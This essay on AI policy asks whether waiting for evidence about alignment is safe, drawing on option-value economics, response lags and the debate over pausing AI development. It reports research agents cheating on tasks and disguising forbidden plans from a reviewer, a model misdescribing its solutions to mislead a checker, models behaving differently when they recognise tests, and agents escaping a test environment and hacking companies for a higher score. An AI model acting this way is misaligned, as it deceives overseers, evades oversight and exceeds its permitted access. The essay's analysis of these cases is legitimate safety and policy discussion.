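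For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas.

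In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, this had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sixty hours is about 2% of the current doubling time, so for failures like these, finding a fix might add almost nothing to the response lag.

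Chen and colleagues caught the research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. In eight attempts, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Failures that weaker models don't have

This speed depends on someone having noticed the failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new in the most capable models or looked too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. An apprentice who has never had the keys to the safe has never stolen from it, but that is little evidence of what they would do with the keys.

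People who think well of present models can still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" and would find it hard to choose between the values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human. Even so, evhub is very worried about alignment in the future.

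Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and these take longer to study. The agents in the experiment tried about 150 methods for each failure. If each attempt had taken three days, five agents working in parallel would have needed 90 days, which is most of a doubling period. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

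Rare failures are difficult for a different reason. If a model passes a number of independent tests without a single failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that

failure rate < about 3 ÷ number of tests

Three hundred tests without a failure show that a model probably fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it probably fails less than once in a million tests would take three million tests without a failure. A model that causes a disaster once in a million sessions has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row.

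Evidence from weaker models is most useful if behaviour changes gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws partly on experience with the company's earlier models to argue that its current ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing. But it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a system at a tenth of the dangerous level might give no warning.

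### What does a passed test prove?

Restaurant inspectors learn less about a kitchen if the cooks know they are coming. How much a passed test reveals about an AI model depends on how often a misaligned model would pass it too:

new odds of misalignment = old odds × (chance that a misaligned model passes ÷ chance that an aligned model passes)

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned. It runs a test that an aligned model would always pass and a misaligned one would pass half the time. After one pass, the chance of misalignment falls to about 5%, and after ten passes on independent tests, to about 0.01%. If a misaligned model usually recognises the tests and passes 95% of them, ten passes lower the chance only to about 6%.

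Models are getting better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, investigators judged that in 43% of audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The critique faults Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

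A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task.

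The blogger had also run a wider set of tests, in which Fable 5.2 cheated far less than any other model, and had begun to think Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. The few cases the automatic grader flagged looked at first like grading errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, which had misled the person checking them.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

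The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating mentioned both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. If a model's guess about a test's purpose can raise or lower its score, nobody can correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every good result.

### Seeing why a model behaved well

Investigators could tell alignment from its imitation if they knew why a model had behaved well. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and other AI systems monitor that text along with the model's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, warned in May that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were likely to weaken. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is now happening. In the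 technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a similar reason for changing the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, but it now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

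At the current pace, time horizons grow about threefold in 6 months and 32-fold in 18 months. A method that researchers develop on today's models will therefore have to work on much more capable ones by the time it is ready.

People outside the companies have even less evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from in their October review of the misalignment section, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after its comments. But a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

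### Why infection counts were easier to read

No measurement of alignment has an agreed meaning in the way that COVID-19 infection counts did. In March 2020, British advisers disagreed about how fast the virus was spreading, but they all knew that more infections meant a worse epidemic.

| Observation | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new model fails fewer tests | Training improved its behaviour | It recognises the tests |
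| Developers report more incidents | They are searching more thoroughly | Models misbehave more often |
| Monitors raise fewer alarms | Agents break fewer rules | Agents write down less of their reasoning |

Infection counts had a milder version of this problem. Wider testing could inflate their growth, but epidemiologists could check them against hospital figures. Comparing alignment tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, provides a similar check, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two.

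This check works for failures that happen often. It can't give early warning of a failure that a model would commit only when it had a real chance of success, because the real-use data would contain no earlier cases. Early COVID-19 cases could give warning because the timing of patients' symptoms didn't depend on how full the hospitals were.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentions a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred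 roads.

The dilemma makes the required lead harder to achieve because the response lag grows with time. Suppose a laboratory could stop using a model within a week when only a few researchers rely on it, but would need six months once the model writes and checks most of its code. At the current doubling time, the decisive evidence could come from a model at about 96% of the dangerous level when the lag is a week, but would have to come from one at less than a third of that level when the lag is six months. The laboratory learns more about the model in the meantime, but the longer lag means it needs the evidence earlier.

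Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions, because good theory can provide evidence before the harm exists. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from chemistry eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Lindsey says Anthropic needs research to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour, so AI developers don't yet have a comparable theory for alignment.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong. For example, a laboratory might make sure that enough of its staff can work without its newest model, so that it could withdraw the model within days. This would shorten the response lag, so evidence could arrive later and still leave time to act. It wouldn't help with a failure that was irreversible from the start.

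### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

Evidence of danger will probably arrive before evidence of safety, because one failure can show that a danger exists, while a claim of safety has to cover every situation that matters. In that limited sense, evidence of danger has already arrived, since the four break-ins show that Claude models can gain unauthorised access to real systems without anyone intending it.

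It is much less certain whether such evidence will be decisive in time. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of configuration mistake, so a company could reasonably treat them as a problem with the tests. A pessimist could reply that the models still broke into real systems. Early failures are also likely to be small enough for developers to fix one at a time, and a fix can remove the warning without removing its cause. Chen and colleagues used unseen tests and simulated conversations to check that their improvements were genuine, but they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

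Each new model needs new evidence of safety. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument for safety therefore depends mostly on the absence of such misalignment, and part of the evidence for that absence comes from its own alignment tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it may underestimate how often models recognise tests and how well they can secretly evade oversight.

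When evidence is ambiguous, an institution's rule for acting determines whether development continues. If the institution intervenes only on decisive evidence of danger, development continues while people argue, and the required lead applies in full. Development stops during the argument if the rule instead requires decisive evidence of safety before a more capable system is allowed. Late evidence then delays the new system and its benefits, but the hazard doesn't grow in the meantime, as long as the rule covers everyone who could build such a system.

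## Could waiting for evidence about alignment ever be safe?

Waiting for evidence is safe if the evidence arrives, and the response takes effect, before the hazard reaches a dangerous level. Nobody can show that this is true of AI at its current pace, and it is least likely to be true for institutions that take years to respond. Slowing AI development first would make waiting safer, but the waiting periods that Anthropic has adopted or proposed would probably gain only weeks or months.

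### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is better to put off a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Developing it is irreversible, but people who leave it wild can still develop it later, when they know more about its value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

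Suppose a village owns an old wood. It can sell the timber for £100,000 today or, because prices are falling, for £90,000 in a year. A biologist is looking for a rare beetle there and will report in a year. There is an even chance that the beetle is present, in which case the standing wood will earn £180,000 from visitors. Without the beetle, the standing wood will earn nothing.

If the village had to decide for good today, it would fell the wood, because felling brings in £100,000 and keeping the wood brings in £90,000 on average. If it waits for the report, it can keep the wood if the beetle is there, which brings in £180,000, and fell it otherwise, which brings in £90,000. The average is £135,000, which is £35,000 more than felling today.

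The *option value* of waiting is the value of being able to use new information (the OECD's more exact term is "quasi-option value"). Without the report, waiting would have been worth only £90,000, so the option value is £45,000. The option value is zero if the biologist never reports, or if the village will fell the wood whatever the biologist finds.

### Rules can be hard to reverse too

People who want early limits on AI can compare unchecked development to felling the wood, because nobody could undo a takeover by misaligned AI. Their opponents can use the same argument against early limits. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, and gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment with only one use. A company that rebuilds its data centres to comply with a new rule doesn't get its money back if the government repeals the rule a year later.

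*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the environmental argument relates to a similar one about business, that a firm can gain by delaying an investment until it knows more. A legislature that delays a law until it knows more about AI is in much the same position. When both acting and waiting are hard to undo, option value alone doesn't settle which is better, and the answer depends on how large and how likely each loss is.

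### How the lag changes the answer

Suppose a government can restrict AI development now or wait for better evidence. Capability doubles every 3.6 months. The restriction costs 10 (billion pounds, for instance) and prevents a disaster if it takes effect in time. The disaster would cost 200. The government's advisers give these chances:

| Headroom | Chance |
|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 5% |
| 6 doublings | 10% |
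| 8 doublings | 15% |
| AI never becomes dangerous | 70% |

In about seven months, or two doublings, research will settle whether the danger is real. If the government waits for the result, there is only a 30% chance that it will have to impose the restriction, so the average cost falls from 10 to 3. But waiting delays the response by two doublings, and the response works only if the headroom is larger than the total delay.

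| Response lag | Lag in doublings | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1 | 10 | 3 | Waiting |
| 11 months | 3 | 10 | 13 | Acting now |
| 18 months | 5 | 20 | 33 | Acting now |
| 25 months | 7 | 40 | 63 | Acting now |
| 32 months | 9 | 70 | 63 | Waiting |

With an 11-month lag, a restriction that the government starts now arrives after three doublings, which is always in time. If the government waits, the restriction arrives after five doublings, which is too late if the headroom is four. There is a 5% chance that the headroom is four, so this adds 10 to the average loss from waiting. Waiting stops having the lower average loss once the lag reaches two doublings, because the lag and the wait together then use up the smallest possible headroom.

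In the last row, waiting is cheaper only because the response would come too late either way, so the restriction would waste money. A government in that position needs to shorten its lag.

In general, waiting is the better choice when

cost of acting × chance that it proves needless > loss × chance that the wait makes the response too late

With the 11-month lag, waiting and acting are equally good when the disaster would do 14 times as much harm as the restriction. Most people would put the harm from an irreversible AI disaster much higher than that, so even a smaller chance of being late would favor acting.

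The example also assumes that the research gives the right answer. Waiting is riskier if the research sometimes misses a real danger. Even for an institution with a lag of only 3.6 months, waiting stops being the better choice if the research misses a real danger more than about one time in eight.

### Does AI meet the conditions for safe waiting?

Waiting is safe in the first row because there is enough headroom, the evidence comes early and convinces the government, the restriction works, and nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime. All of these conditions are in doubt for AI.

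Some well-informed people think there is very little time to wait. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months (1.7 to 3.3 doublings) and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) perhaps in early 2028. People who expect AI to spread slowly would allow much more time. But if there is a substantial chance that Christiano is right, a legislature that takes two years to respond cannot safely wait, though a company that can stop a training run within days might be able to.

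Some evidence did arrive early. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment onto the open internet. They then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

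It is less clear that such evidence would convince a government. Jurkovic thinks lobbying Washington for a pause is promising only if an incident about ten times as severe happens within six months. If the severity of incidents grew at the same rate as time horizons, a tenfold increase would take about a year.

Nobody has tested a response that could slow all the leading developers at once. It is also unclear how much time a slowdown would need to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

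The last condition is the easiest to control, because institutions can meet it by not taking certain steps. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. Letting a model build its successor without human supervision might be just as hard to undo. If every developer avoided both steps, governments could wait more safely even without knowing the headroom. Developers would also have to guard the weights well against theft.

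### How much evidence should a rule need?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, doesn't recommend a way out.

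Several groups have argued for a high standard of evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" measures, the evidence for the risks should be strong. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, a slightly larger group argued that policy should also help produce the evidence.

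Others object more strongly to early rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's first frontier AI bill partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. They also feared the bill would harm American competitiveness.

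*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from getting that evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers lost a chance to learn from it. If governments won't require such reports until they have proof of harm, companies can withhold the information that would prove it.

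A good record may also be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. These cases show that industries can misuse demands for evidence, but in both the danger turned out to be real. Someone who collected scares that came to nothing could use them to argue for waiting.

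The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. This is a reason to check its argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that make companies document and disclose what they know. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard of evidence only to measures that are hard to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, likewise recommends that governments set up reporting that generates evidence. A reporting rule costs little and is fairly easy to repeal, so a small chance of danger can justify one.

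The harder dispute is over limits that slow development. Casado's test works well for harms such as fraud, where people can learn from early cases how much AI adds to an existing problem. But if the harm is a single irreversible failure, there might be no data on marginal risk until it happens.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like the one above. They call it meaningless to estimate the chance of disaster from human-level AI, because nobody has past data to check the estimate against. They are right that the 30% is invented. But a government cannot avoid the choice by declining to estimate, because letting development continue is a bet that there is enough headroom.

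### Waiting while growth is slowed

The analysis so far has assumed that capability keeps doubling at full speed while the government waits. Suppose instead that the government can immediately slow AI progress to a third of its speed, so that capability doubles every 10.8 months. Capability then grows by about one doubling during an 11-month response and two-thirds of a doubling during the seven months of research. The total is well below the smallest headroom of four doublings, so the government can wait for the research and still respond in time.

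Waiting then leads to an average loss of 3, plus the loss from the slowdown, compared with 10 for restricting AI straight away. Slowing down and waiting is therefore better as long as the slowdown causes a loss of less than 7. If the response takes 25 months, restricting AI immediately leads to an average loss of 40 because the restrictions may come too late. The slowdown would then be worthwhile as long as it caused a loss of less than 37.

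Waiting for evidence works best if the evidence comes from research on existing models. If it can come only from a system two doublings more capable than today's, the government has to wait for those two doublings, however slowly they come. If the headroom were four doublings, an 11-month response would arrive in time, but a 25-month response would be too late.

Amodei gives a similar reason for supporting a slowdown now but not in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The models of 2023 could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn much more from them during a slowdown.

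Other proposals would make developers stop if they found a danger, or until they had evidence of safety. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together if tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies building human-level AI should pause in that situation. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.

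### An option to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

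The wording of the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is close to the economists' argument. The signatories warned that society "may need the option to buy time". Developing the tools in advance would also shorten the implementation lag if governments later decided to use them. But the option, like the report on the beetle, is useful only if people are willing to change course, and the signatories acknowledged that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

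### How much time would a 60-day wait gain?

Amodei put forward a more specific plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and outlines a US law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed in two ways, by imposing a waiting period and by blocking the training or use of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

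A waiting period would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about 46% in 60 days (0.55 doublings) and 77% in 90 days (0.82 doublings). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which time horizons would grow by about 9% (0.13 doublings).

The waiting period doesn't stop growth, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Two analyses estimate how much it would delay the development of more powerful AI:

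| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the previous model is only slightly worse, so each wait slows progress only a little. But the rule applies to each new model, so the delays add up and can total more than 60 days. The two analyses are not independent, because both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland also warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

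Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is only about a third of a year. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Critics say the proposal has much the same faults as the rods at Chernobyl, which were too few and too slow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits for six successive models would gain at most 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them.

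The waiting period could still be useful if someone examined the model in the meantime. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold took 83 days, so a 90-day wait would give outside evaluators time for a similar review before the model helped build its successor, but a 14-day wait would not.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's choice of a shorter, 14-day wait to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and security. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's research continues.

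Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose safeguards have fallen behind. Deciding whether safeguards are adequate means interpreting the ambiguous evidence about alignment, and Lifland expects unavoidable disputes over such decisions. An inspector could check whether a company obeyed a limit on computing power without knowing whether its model was aligned.

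### Who would the rules favour?

Some critics see these proposals as an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought this accusation before. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the latest plan has met with little enthusiasm outside the company.

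Parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with the accusation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would not have to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite of both.

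A compulsory wait might benefit Anthropic, because it would stop the company's closest rivals from overtaking it while it delays its own models. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and also reduce the danger.

### What if rivals don't slow down?

Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all of them slowed down but gains by racing ahead whatever the others do. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader stopped, the next company would reach the same level a few months later, so the world would gain roughly one doubling time.

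Häggström thinks a company should stop, whatever its competitors do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that. Supporters of this position also hope that stopping would alert the public.

A law binding every American company would remove the problem within the United States. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to work together without waiting for such a law, and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei replies that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

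Neither approach would bind China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a two-year delay would use up all of it. Amodei wants tighter export controls to slow China's progress, and he supports talks with China on AI safety.

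Lifland argues that a safe slowdown would take far longer than the United States' lead over China allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how long alignment research will take. If it takes less than a year, slowing down American companies alone might be enough.

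### A rush or a slump afterwards?

A pause might only store up progress for later. Suppose developers stop training new models for a year, but chips and methods, which normally account for half the growth in capability, keep improving. Capability would normally have doubled 3.3 times that year. The first model after the pause could then be nearly 1.7 doublings ahead of the last one before it, with no intermediate models for researchers to study.

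annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, tries to avoid this problem by delaying the use of a model instead of its training. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version it wanted to use. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, so less progress would pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release a version early, for example to stop another AI model that was already doing damage.

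wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite of a rush. Fast progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably cause a long slump in AI funding, and restarting would be difficult. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This is an option-value argument against pausing, because it treats the pause as the step that people cannot undo.

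Short delays seem unlikely to cause such a slump. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced its waiting period and the delay to its next model. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to the many years of slower development that Lifland thinks alignment needs.
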